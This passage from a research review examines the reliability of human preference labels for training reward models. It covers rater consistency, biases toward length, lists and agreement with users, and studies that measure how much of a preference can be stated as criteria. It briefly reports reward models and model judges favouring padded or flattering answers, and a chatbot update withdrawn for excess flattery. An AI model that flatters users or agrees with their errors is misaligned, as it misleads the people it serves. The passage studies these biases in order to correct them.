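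Preferences seem less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two answers to their own past questions, one of which drew on stored personal information. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and favored the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with such a small sample the difference could be due to chance.

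A repeat rate of 68% can describe very different raters. Leaving ties aside, someone who picks their usual favorite in each pair 80% of the time will repeat a choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. So will someone who has a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). The first rater has a weak preference on every pair, while the second has non-attitudes on most of them. Showing each pair a third time wouldn't distinguish them, because all three choices would match 52% of the time for both raters. With four showings, all the choices would match 41% of the time for the first rater and 44% for the second, so detecting the difference would take a large number of pairs.

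A consistency filter should keep a larger share of labels based on tacit preferences than of labels based on non-attitudes, but it will also keep a larger share of those based on a steady bias. Suppose a developer has 1,000 unexplained labels of the three kinds below and keeps only those where the rater makes the same choice again a month later. Raters with tacit preferences pick their usual favorite 80% of the time, and biased raters follow their bias 90% of the time.

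| What lies behind the label | Labels | Chance of the same choice again | Labels kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit preference | 400 | 68% | 272 | 40% | 43% |
| Non-attitude | 400 | 50% | 200 | 40% | 31% |
| Steady bias | 200 | 82% | 164 | 20% | 26% |

The filter removes half of the non-attitudes and makes the tacit preferences more reliable, since 94% of those it keeps match the rater's usual favorite. Training only on explained labels would discard all 272 of them. But biased labels now make up a larger share of the data. Also requiring an explanation wouldn't remove all the biased labels, since a rater like the one in the rice example could write "more thorough".

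A developer could also filter by strength of preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" choices for its reward model, because the slight preferences were less repeatable. That may suit the paper's purpose, but differences in rhythm matter most when two answers are otherwise close, and raters probably mark one of them as only slightly better. Discarding slight preferences could therefore remove much of the same evidence that training only on explained choices removes. The paper's rating form also had an optional box for notes, so a larger study of this kind could test whether people repeat explained choices more often than unexplained ones.

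Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy in other kinds of annotation too. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and a language model each scored the sections of 50 research papers twice. The model's two sets of rankings correlated at 0.95 and the people's at 0.89, but the paper warns that a model can repeat the same bias every time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share the biases those conditions produce, so checking whether the raters agree won't remove those biases.

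### Length and formatting

Researchers look for consistent bias by finding features that predict which answer people choose, then judging whether those features should affect the choice. By 2024, studies had reported that people tend to choose longer answers, rate assertive answers as more factual than they are, and favor answers that agree with the user. More recent audits measure how strong these tendencies are.

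The preference for longer answers is widespread but moderate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers, and 57.7% of those in PRISM. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that individual surface features had only weak effects in HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic.

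Language models that judge answers can favor length even more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 15 trained annotators compare answers in seven languages. They spent about 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts where necessary, and wrote a reason for every judgment. Ten of the twelve language models that judged the same pairs favored longer answers more often than the annotators did. Asking the models for reasons didn't consistently bring their verdicts closer to the annotators', and the models could justify verdicts the annotators disagreed with.

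Longer answers sometimes contain more of what the reader needs, so choosing one isn't necessarily a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two methods of removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. A better test for length bias varies the length while keeping the content the same.

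In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They first examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset widely used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

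On these controlled pairs, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features overall, with an average correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices. For reward models trained on the dataset, the correlation was 0.36. People did favor lists, though, and were about evenly split on flattery. Across the five features, the choices of the models tested differed from the majority human choice in 39.4% of cases.

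The study can't show that asking for reasons removed the bias. The people judging four of the five features had to write a justification, but no comparison group judged the same pairs without giving reasons. The rewriting may also have made the padding and jargon easy to spot. The rewritten answers turned "reduces stress" into "notable reductions in cortisol levels", whereas the padding in an ordinary answer might be one extra paragraph that looks helpful.

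Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried a remedy that keeps every original label, training the reward models on extra pairs in which an answer with an exaggerated feature loses. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The remedy works only for biases that somebody has identified, though researchers have begun to automate the search for others.

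### Would raters name the feature?

PRISM offers evidence on whether people would mention such features as reasons. Before their conversations, participants scored how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Afterwards, they scored how much each had influenced their choice of the best answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these scores with the text of 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which were not among the listed qualities, predicted ratings at least as well as text measures designed to capture those qualities.

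People's reasons matched their impressions of an answer better than they matched its measurable features. As in the stocking experiment, someone who calls an answer "helpful" may be describing a real impression without revealing that the answer's length helped create it.

Some people mentioned length when they could comment freely. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. For these people, length was an articulable preference that a fixed list of qualities had left out. A form that covers only helpfulness and accuracy can therefore make a preference look unexplained even when the rater could have stated it.

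Chen and colleagues also found stable differences in how much people reward length. A reader who wants detail and one who mistakes padding for substance would therefore both pass a consistency check.

### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with a user is often the right response, so an audit has to check whether the user's claim was sound. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge both the soundness of the claim and how far each answer endorsed it. They studied HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the last of which has raters from five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

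In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
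| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Part of the preference for agreement is therefore justified, since people should favor an answer that confirms a true claim. But Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement most strongly on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where the user needed correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified labels could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. Biased feedback can also affect released models, as in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that users' votes had apparently helped make more flattering.

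Few raters would write "it agrees with the user" as a reason, because those who share the user's mistake think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues predict that if shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this prediction, because its voters judge answers to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

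### Confident tone

Evidence on confident tone is less direct. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong statements when it expressed no doubt, but only 34% when the researchers added a hedge. Acceptance of correct statements, which had no hedges, barely changed. These figures measure belief rather than preference, but a rater who believes a false statement will probably prefer the answer containing it and give accuracy as the reason, so someone would have to check the facts to discover the mistake.

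People don't always prefer an authoritative style, however. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compares several styles an AI system can use to advise people on whether a claim is true. A style called "Oracle" improved people's accuracy the most but ranked about midway in their preferences. They most liked a style that offered an alternative way to frame the claim. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, warns that visitors may favor longer, more confident answers with more emojis, and notes that this tendency is hard to separate from what they genuinely like.

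### When disagreement reflects different standards

Some of what looks like noise may come from people applying different standards. Li and colleagues created PluriHarms to study disagreement about harm, and they object to averaging it away. People who had experienced abuse online, for example, tended to give higher harm scores, and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers included interactions between them.

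Li and colleagues found stronger evidence by predicting individual raters' scores. They gave GPT-5 a person's scores on 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's scores on the other 50. Its average error was 19.5 points out of 100, compared with 25.6 points when it used all the raters' average scores to predict averages. If people had scored at random, their earlier scores would have been of little use. Some of the improvement may come from habits in using the scale, such as never going above 70, but the result suggests that many raters had standards of their own.

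This doesn't contradict Ghafouri and colleagues, who studied disagreement within each rater rather than between raters. A person can have a stable sense of what is harmful and still respond inconsistently to technical wording about reactors. They also note that raters may understand "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both raters can judge consistently, so repeating items won't reveal the misunderstanding.

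If raters have different standards, a developer could try to model each person separately, but most people supply too few labels. In PRISM, which has a median of six conversations per person, Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved the prediction of choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved it by 1.11 points.

Raters' reasons can help with this problem even if the developer never uses them to discard labels. If one rater writes "gives the dose" and another writes "calmed me down", the developer learns that they were answering different questions and can clarify the instructions or keep the two kinds of label apart. Interviewing a sample of raters might be enough to find this out. Deleting the labels of raters who can't explain their choices could remove one of the two standards from the data without anyone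 noticing it was there.

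## How much of a recorded preference can be put into words

Audits for length bias or flattery start from a feature someone already suspects. Researchers can also start from the labels and search for the written criteria that best predict them. To measure the articulability gap, they train a *full model* directly on the texts and judgments, and a *criteria model* whose only input is each text's scores on a list of criteria. They then test both models on judgments left out of training.

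They usually report the results as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one story that readers upvoted and one that they didn't. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the upvoted story the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, so the part of the signal that the criteria capture is

articulable share = (AUC of the criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

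If the full model has an AUC of 0.8 and the criteria model 0.7, the share is 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%, and the remaining 33% is the gap. The full model may miss things that people respond to, so the share describes only what that model could learn about people's judgment.

### Named features in chat answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for nameable features in seven datasets of preference labels. Their method works like this:

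1. Software turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarizes its content, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that has to rebuild its input from a few active parts, re-expresses each difference using 32 features. About four are active for any one pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these verdicts correlate with its values.
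4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

Nobody has to guess in advance what raters care about, and the first three steps don't use the labels. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. In the published version, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) explain that correctness might dominate raters' choices on these questions and that embeddings probably don't capture it.

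They report AUCs for five of the datasets. The last column of the table gives one feature with a large effect and how much it changes an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Reward model | Features | Articulable share | Described features that predicted choices | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% | 7 of 22 | Refuses the request: −31 |
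| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% | 13 of 23 | Informative answer, not a refusal or brief reply: +44 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% | 29 of 31 | Prose instead of lists: −48 |
| Reddit comments | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% | 12 of 25 | Concise, direct advice: +31 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% | 15 of 24 | Expresses uncertainty or deflects: −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | – | – | – | 7 of 16 | Fulfills a harmful request: −34 |
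| Tülu 3 | – | – | – | 15 of 19 | Coherent, fluent language: +43 |

The shares average 67%, so a few features account for most of what a reward model can predict about these choices. Allowing 128 features instead of 32 didn't improve the predictions.

Some of the missing 33% is lost when the software compresses each answer into an embedding, before anyone tries to name anything, so not all of it is beyond words. Predicting choices from the embeddings alone gave an average AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.766 for the reward models and 0.672 for the features, so the compression accounts for about two thirds of the shortfall. On HH-RLHF, the AUC similarly falls from 0.789 to 0.647 at that step and then to 0.587 with the features. A low share on that dataset may therefore reflect the embeddings more than the raters.

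In another respect, 67% may be too high, because the predictions use each feature's numerical values, which its description captures only in part. On average, about 20 of the 32 features had a description that passed the check, and the correlation between descriptions and values averaged 0.33 across all 32. Someone with only the descriptions would probably predict the choices less well.

Some of Community Alignment's raters explained their choices in writing, so their reasons could be compared with the statistical features. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The model judging the matches ignored direction, so an explanation that praised a feature counted even if responses with that feature usually lost. The overlap between raters' reasons and the statistical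 features is well beyond chance, but about 40% of the explanations mentioned none of the active features.

### A preference can be easy to state and still be bad

Chatbot Arena has the highest articulable share in the table, yet its labels include some of the worst judgments. Its voters dislike refusals more than anything else. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was most active, they found that the refusals were mostly appropriate and that voters had overwhelmingly chosen the unsafe answer. A voter could easily explain such a choice ("it did what I asked"), so training only on explained preferences would keep the label.

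Naming the feature made it possible to correct the labels. The researchers reversed the 1,000 labels on which the feature was most active and retrained a reward model. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other abilities didn't measurably suffer. This method discards no labels and doesn't require raters to give reasons.

A named feature also may not be the rater's reason for choosing an answer. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that raters disliked hearing about sustainability when they had asked for something else, such as what to wear to a formal event. They weren't obviously hostile to the subject, since 75% of them described themselves as politically center or left. A developer who turned the feature into the rule "don't mention sustainability"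 would misunderstand the preference, even though the rule fits the pattern in the data.

In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a method developed by Arduin Findeis and others, compresses recorded judgments into such a list. A language model reads individual pairs of answers and proposes principles that would explain the choices. The method then groups similar proposals and ranks them by testing them against the recorded choices.

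Movva and colleagues tested whether the top ten features from their method and the top ten principles from the inverse method helped to predict choices on each of five datasets. Overall, 43 of their 50 features did, compared with 28 of the inverse method's 50 principles. The inverse method tended to produce general principles, such as answering "with creativity and clarity", and missed Arena's preference for unsafe answers. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, 8 of its principles remained useful in a single regression that included both lists, compared with 4 of the features. So neither list fully covers what people can say about these choices.

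### Judgments from outside the laboratory

Spangher and colleagues applied the comparison to texts written for purposes other than training chatbots. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments, divided into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: software, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. Most of the judgments are anonymous totals, including 219 million reactions to news organizations' tweets and 76 million upvotes on jokes. About 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes.

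The researchers didn't hire anyone to compare texts. They used *found* judgments, which people had made in the course of their work or leisure:

- **Gatekeepers' verdicts**, such as whether a conference accepted a paper.
- **Expert selections**, such as prizes and best-of lists.
- **Community votes**, such as upvotes and citations.

Hardly any of the data records a reason, so explained-only training would discard almost all of it.

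For each task they compared three models. The first uses only the outputs of computer programs, such as a paragraph count for a story or test results for a piece of code. The second, the criteria model, also uses scores from a language model that rates each text against written criteria. The third, the full model, is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on the texts and the recorded judgments, with or without the criteria scores, whichever predicts better.

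Automated checks often test for something other than what people prefer. On a mathematics forum, automated checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the questioner would accept (an AUC of at most 0.55). Written criteria such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" predicted it better, with an AUC of about 0.65.

### Searching for criteria, and estimating what the search missed

A gap means little if the researchers missed good criteria. Spangher and colleagues therefore drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and used language models to generate more. They showed the models examples that the current criteria had misclassified, had them propose new criteria, and repeated the process until it stopped helping. For upvotes on stories in r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt,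 eight criteria gave an AUC of 0.607 and 144 gave 0.665.

To estimate the value of criteria still undiscovered, they borrowed *capture-recapture* methods from ecology. If a biologist's latest catches are mostly species already on the list, few common species remain unseen. If many are new, the list is far from complete. Here each criterion is a species, and the estimate is

value still missing ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

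where G is the improvement in AUC that the search has achieved, and μ is the share of the last round's proposals that nobody had proposed before. For story upvotes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the missing criteria should add at most 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009. That would raise the criteria model from 0.665 to 0.674.

The formula assumes that a search tends to find valuable criteria before trivial ones. To test it, the researchers stopped seven searches at various points and compared the bound with what the remaining rounds added. A footnote reports that the bound held at all 30 points, but the results in the appendix show it holding at 18, with two borderline cases. Most failures came early in a search. From the third round on, the bound held at 13 of 16 points.

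A more serious problem with the bound is that criteria from a different search can push the AUC past it. Spangher and colleagues also ran several published discovery methods, and adding those methods' criteria to their own raised the AUC for story upvotes to 0.703, above the bound of 0.674. The extra criteria added more than the bound allowed in 10 of the 13 tasks they checked. The bound therefore applies to what more of the same search would find, not to everything somebody could put into words.

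### Removing misleading cues

The full model's predictions can also improve for reasons unrelated to quality. It might learn that stories with many blank lines get more upvotes, which would widen the gap without showing any unstated judgment of quality. Spangher and colleagues looked for such cues by scrambling the words of a text to see whether a supposed measure of quality still predicted the outcome, and by comparing texts of similar length, age or topic to see whether it stopped predicting the outcome. They then used a language model to judge whether each suspicious feature concerned the quality of the work or only the circumstances in which the work appeared.

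A test of the audit added a footnote mark to 55% of successful jokes and 15% of unsuccessful ones. The audit detected the mark, even when it was disguised as a point of craft called "typographic closure after the punchline".

They controlled for the cues they found in three ways. When a cue was widespread, they compared only texts that shared it. They also deleted material such as signatures, and statistically subtracted the influence of the remaining cues from a model's scores. This subtraction makes a large difference to the results.

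### How much the criteria captured

For story upvotes, the criteria model had an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulable share is therefore

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

The table gives the AUCs for one or two tasks in each field, with the share worked out in the same way.

| Field | What the models predicted | Programs only | With written criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
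|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Answer accepted on Stack Overflow | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Mathematics | Votes on an answer | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Law | Agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Academia | Citations of a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Journalism | Article on the BBC's most-read list | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Fiction | Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
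| Fiction | Editor's list of the best very short stories | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | No gap |
| Humor | Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |

On average across each field's tasks, criteria captured at least 85% of the signal in software, mathematics, law and journalism. The gaps were widest in fiction and academic peer review, at 34–39%. The largest gap in software was 28%, on the task of whether maintainers accept a proposed change to a program. The paper marks the full model for that task as provisional.

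Humor surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be among the hardest fields to put into words. One of the best criteria for jokes was whether the punchline depended on misdirection, which a comedy teacher might well explain. Another was how shareable the joke was, which hardly explains anything because the language model judging the joke has to rely on its own sense of what people will share, as in Ryle's regress. If vague criteria let the judge's unstated knowledge into the criteria model, the measured gap will be too small.

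### Experts' selections and crowds' votes

Expert selections were the easiest to put into words and community votes the hardest. Within academia, criteria captured 64% of the signal for selection as a conference highlight, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The gap also tended to be wider where more people took part in each judgment, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks.

Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, since a large group can share standards that nobody has written down. But experts may also choose differently because they expect to defend their choices. Nguyen describes professionals who limit themselves to presentable decisions in this way. A small gap could then mean that the experts had left their tacit preferences out of their choices. Expert selections are also hard for any model to predict. AUCs were around 0.6 for the best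 very short stories, so the finding of "no gap" there means only that neither model learned much.

Pooling groups with different standards can also produce a gap. On moderators' removals of posts from four Reddit forums about books and fiction, one shared criteria model reached an AUC of 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. A criteria model fitted only to r/books, one of the four, reached 0.837. The standards of r/books moderators could largely be put into words, but a single set of weights for all four forums couldn't capture them. Pooling doesn't explain the gap for story upvotes, which stayed almost the same when the researchers fitted separate criteria models to different kinds of story.

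### When the two models choose differently

A difference in AUC doesn't show how often a developer would pick the wrong answer, so Spangher and colleagues had each model pick one text from groups of human-written texts, such as several answers to one question, from which people had already made a choice. *Selection regret* is how much more often the full model's pick was one that people had chosen than another model's was. A regret of 0.061 means the full model's pick matched people's choices in about six more of every 100 groups.

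| Task | Selection regret (95% confidence interval) | Full model right : criteria model right, when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers | 0.171 (0.125 to 0.216) | 4.4 : 1 |
| Acceptance of papers | 0.109 (0.078 to 0.140) | 2.1 : 1 |
| Accepted mathematics answers | 0.067 (0.029 to 0.103) | 1.4 : 1 |
| Papers singled out as highlights | 0.065 (0.020 to 0.109) | 1.3 : 1 |
| Story upvotes | 0.061 (0.013 to 0.107) | 1.5 : 1 |

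Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks. When the researchers widened the gap by removing criteria at random, regret tended to grow. But a small gap in one task can produce more regret than a larger gap in another, because regret also depends on how close the candidates are. Accepted mathematics answers had a smaller gap than votes on mathematics answers but a larger regret (0.068 against 0.014).

Both measures count agreement with what people chose. A full model that relies on a misleading cue would also score well, so selection regret can't show that its choices were in better taste.

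A further experiment tested how choosing by written criteria affects machine-written text. The candidates for each prompt were the human responses and 18 texts that three language models wrote under six kinds of instruction, such as to write casually or in a literary style. The full model's highest-scoring candidate ranked, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's list, while the criteria model's ranked only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's list. Choosing by criteria therefore lost more of what the full model scores highly than choosing by the full model lost of what the criteria model scores highly.

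We should expect some asymmetry, because the full model can learn the qualities that the criteria describe, while the criteria model can't learn the ones they miss. No people judged these candidates, and both rankings may be wrong. The researchers also didn't train a language model against either model, so they haven't shown how far its writing would drift. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes is a reason to expect a larger loss under strong optimization, but this experiment only involved picking from a fixed set.

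Across 7,236 machine-written stories, the criteria model favored escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had plenty of escalation and payoff. The full model chose a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue.

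The leading written criteria for stories included "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds", but the criteria model still gave rhythm less weight than the full model did. Naming a quality makes a preference for it articulable only if the judge can apply the name well.

### Testing the 57%

The AUC of 0.792 for story upvotes was measured before any cues were statistically subtracted. The researchers had already compared like with like and deleted removable material, but subtracting 70 remaining cues lowers the full model's AUC to 0.737. The AUC levels off near 0.74 as they subtract more cues, so subtracting further cues of the same kind would probably make little difference.

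The criteria model's 0.665 may also be too low, since adding criteria from other methods raises it to 0.703. Adding the 0.009 allowance for undiscovered criteria brings it to 0.712. The articulable share depends heavily on which of these figures go into the formula.

| Criteria model | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.665 (the researchers' own criteria) | 0.792 (before subtraction) | 57% |
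| 0.703 (with criteria from other methods) | 0.792 | 70% |
| 0.665 | 0.737 (after subtraction) | 70% |
| 0.703 | 0.737 | 86% |
| 0.712 (with the allowance for undiscovered criteria) | 0.737 | 89% |

The last three rows probably overstate the share. They subtract cues from the full model but not from the criteria model, which may rely on some of the same cues. Subtraction also removes real quality that correlates with a cue. If better stories tend to be longer, subtracting length also removes some of the difference in quality.

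For this reason the researchers put more weight on another test, in which they gave one model both the written criteria and the known cues and measured how much the full model could add. For story upvotes it added 0.099, most of the original gap of 0.127. The full model has therefore learned something that neither the criteria nor the known cues contain, though what it learned could include cues that nobody has identified.

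The evidence is weaker for most other tasks. The field table and the averages by field use figures from before the researchers subtracted cues. They did this subtraction for 13 tasks, and the full model stayed above the criteria model in only three. For citations, the full model fell from 0.884 to 0.773, which raises the articulable share from 58% to 82%. For acceptance of papers, it fell from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the criteria model's 0.668, and for joke upvotes it fell from 0.747 to 0.641, well below the criteria model's 0.721. The researchers regard these results as uninformative because the subtraction is so severe. But the claim of a gap in nearly every field then rests on figures that may include misleading cues.

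### Is the gap tacit preference?

Spangher and colleagues define the gap as what the criteria model fails to predict. They argue that part of this gap is tacit by ruling out other explanations one at a time, but several of those explanations remain possible.

The judge may not be capable enough to apply the criteria accurately. In most tasks a single language model with 31 billion parameters scored the texts, and a criteria model has no information about a text beyond its judge's scores. Six other judges, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, were tested on one mathematics task and one software task. Changing the judge moved the AUC by at most 0.031, and combining all seven improved on the best single judge by only about 0.005. But the judges often disagreed about individual criteria, and the test didn't include fiction, where a stronger judge might detect more. Articulability therefore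 depends on both the list of criteria and the judge applying it, so the same list could leave a much wider gap with one judge than with another.

The criteria may also describe what experts know poorly, since no expert wrote a rubric for the study. A novelist and a researcher working through particular stories might find criteria that an automated search misses, much as Biederman and Shiffrar found a rule for sexing chicks.

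Two people read 50 texts from each task that the full model rated much more highly than the criteria model did. They noticed clear writing, a twist, or a new idea. They could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further, and turning their observations into criteria did little to close the gap between the models. Novelty is a good example, because judging it requires knowing what other people have written. The full model had been trained on thousands of other stories from the same forum, while the judge scored each story separately.

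Finally, votes and citations reflect exposure as well as quality. A story posted early in a discussion has more time to collect upvotes, and citations partly measure attention. Exposure that is unrelated to the text lowers every model's AUC without creating a gap between models, but exposure that can be predicted from the text, for example from a fashionable term that attracts readers, does create one. Community totals also don't show who voted, so researchers can't distinguish a preference that most readers share from one held by a particular group.

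### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Movva and colleagues emphasize how much a few named features explain, while Spangher and colleagues emphasize how much a long list of criteria leaves unexplained, but their results are similar. The features in Movva and colleagues' study explained an average of 67% of the signal in preference data. The unexplained third is about as much as Spangher and colleagues found in fiction and peer review. On Reddit, where both studies used votes on comments or posts that people had written, the explained shares were 65% for comments in general, 57% for stories and 85% for jokes.

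The remaining differences come partly from the texts being compared. Two chatbot answers to the same question often differ in obvious ways, for instance because one refuses or uses a list, and four features can describe much of such a difference. Two human stories written to the same prompt can differ in plot, voice and pacing at once. The setting in which people judge the texts also matters. A paid rater comparing answers for a researcher may rely on qualities that are easy to defend, whereas someone upvoting a story doesn't expect to justify the vote.

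The studies also count different things as preference. Movva and colleagues include headings and lists among the features that explain people's choices, so a taste for formatting raises the share of preference they count as articulable. Spangher and colleagues try to remove features like these as misleading cues. The baselines differ too, since Movva and colleagues did not remove such cues from the reward models they compared their features with.

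The measured articulable share depends heavily on the method, too. Spangher and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs, an earlier technique by Movva and others that also finds features with sparse autoencoders. On story upvotes it reached an AUC of at most 0.602, which would make the articulable share 35% instead of 57%. A stronger search might likewise find more in the chat data than Movva and colleagues did.

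Neither study compared explained labels with unexplained ones. Researchers could start with Community Alignment, because some of its labels come with a written explanation. They could measure both models' AUCs separately for raters who gave a reason when asked and for raters who couldn't. If the full model did no better than chance on the unexplained labels, those labels would probably be mostly non-attitudes or other noise. If the full model predicted them well and the criteria model didn't, even after researchers removed misleading cues, the labels would be good candidates for tacit preferences.

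## Training with reasons written by people

Asking raters for written reasons may change the training data in two ways. It can alter how people judge, as it did for the women choosing posters, and the reasons may teach a model something that the choices alone don't. Experiments with paid online workers have tested the first effect, and their results are more favorable to asking for reasons than those of the poster experiment.

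### Asking workers for evidence

For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge how relevant web pages were to a search. In one version of the task, workers rated each page on a four-point scale. In another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. The researchers collected five ratings for each of 700 pages in each version and compared them with official judgments from TREC, a long-running US program for testing search engines.

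| Measure | Rating only | Rating with excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Experienced workers' time per page | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The researchers calculated these figures without using the excerpts or discarding any ratings, so the improvement came from asking workers for excerpts. The requirement probably made workers read more carefully or drove away those who wouldn't, and either would reduce random error in the labels.

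Carelessness was less of a problem in the jam experiment, where the students had no incentive to skip the tasting. A web page also contains evidence a worker can point to, whereas the reasons for liking a jam are harder to find. Asking for evidence may help when people are tempted to rush and the evidence is on the page, even if asking for reasons distorts judgments of taste.

The small difference in time applies only to workers who judged at least 20 pages, who made up 8% of the workers but supplied about half the judgments. Even they took longer on their first few pages when they had to find an excerpt. Both versions of the task paid five cents a page, so Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, warn that slower workers may have avoided the excerpt version, abandoned it or rushed it. Kutlu and colleagues did find that both experienced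 workers (78.5% against 63%) and less experienced ones (74.7% against 61.5%) were more accurate in the excerpt version. Experience therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though the workers who stayed may have differed in other ways.

The cost comparison also depends on equal pay. At five cents per worker, three workers who supplied excerpts approached 90% accuracy for 15 cents a page, while five who only rated reached 86% for 25 cents. But the researchers had paid ten cents for the excerpt version in a pilot study, and at that rate the three workers would cost 30 cents a page. In a 2007 study that Kutlu and colleagues describe, marking the supporting words in film reviews doubled the time trusted annotators needed.

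Evidence on reasons in people's own words is less encouraging. Kutlu and colleagues discuss a 2016 experiment by Drapeau and others in which workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after seeing an opposing argument. Accuracy generally improved, but spending the same money on more labels without justifications improved it more. In a 2017 image-labeling study by Chang and others, asking for justifications without using them didn't improve accuracy. Excerpts may work better because software can check that they come from the page, whereas workers writing their own reasons can give a vague one, such as "seems relevant", for any page.

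Excerpts also suit some judgments better than others. A rater can quote one sentence to show that a page is relevant, but showing that it isn't relevant requires the whole page. Some workers who rejected a page entered "N/A" or a stock phrase saying that the text hadn't helped, so discarding labels without a proper excerpt would probably remove more "not relevant" verdicts than "relevant" ones. A rater who prefers a line of verse for its rhythm has a similar problem, because quoting the line doesn't explain what is good about it.

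### Using the excerpts to correct labels

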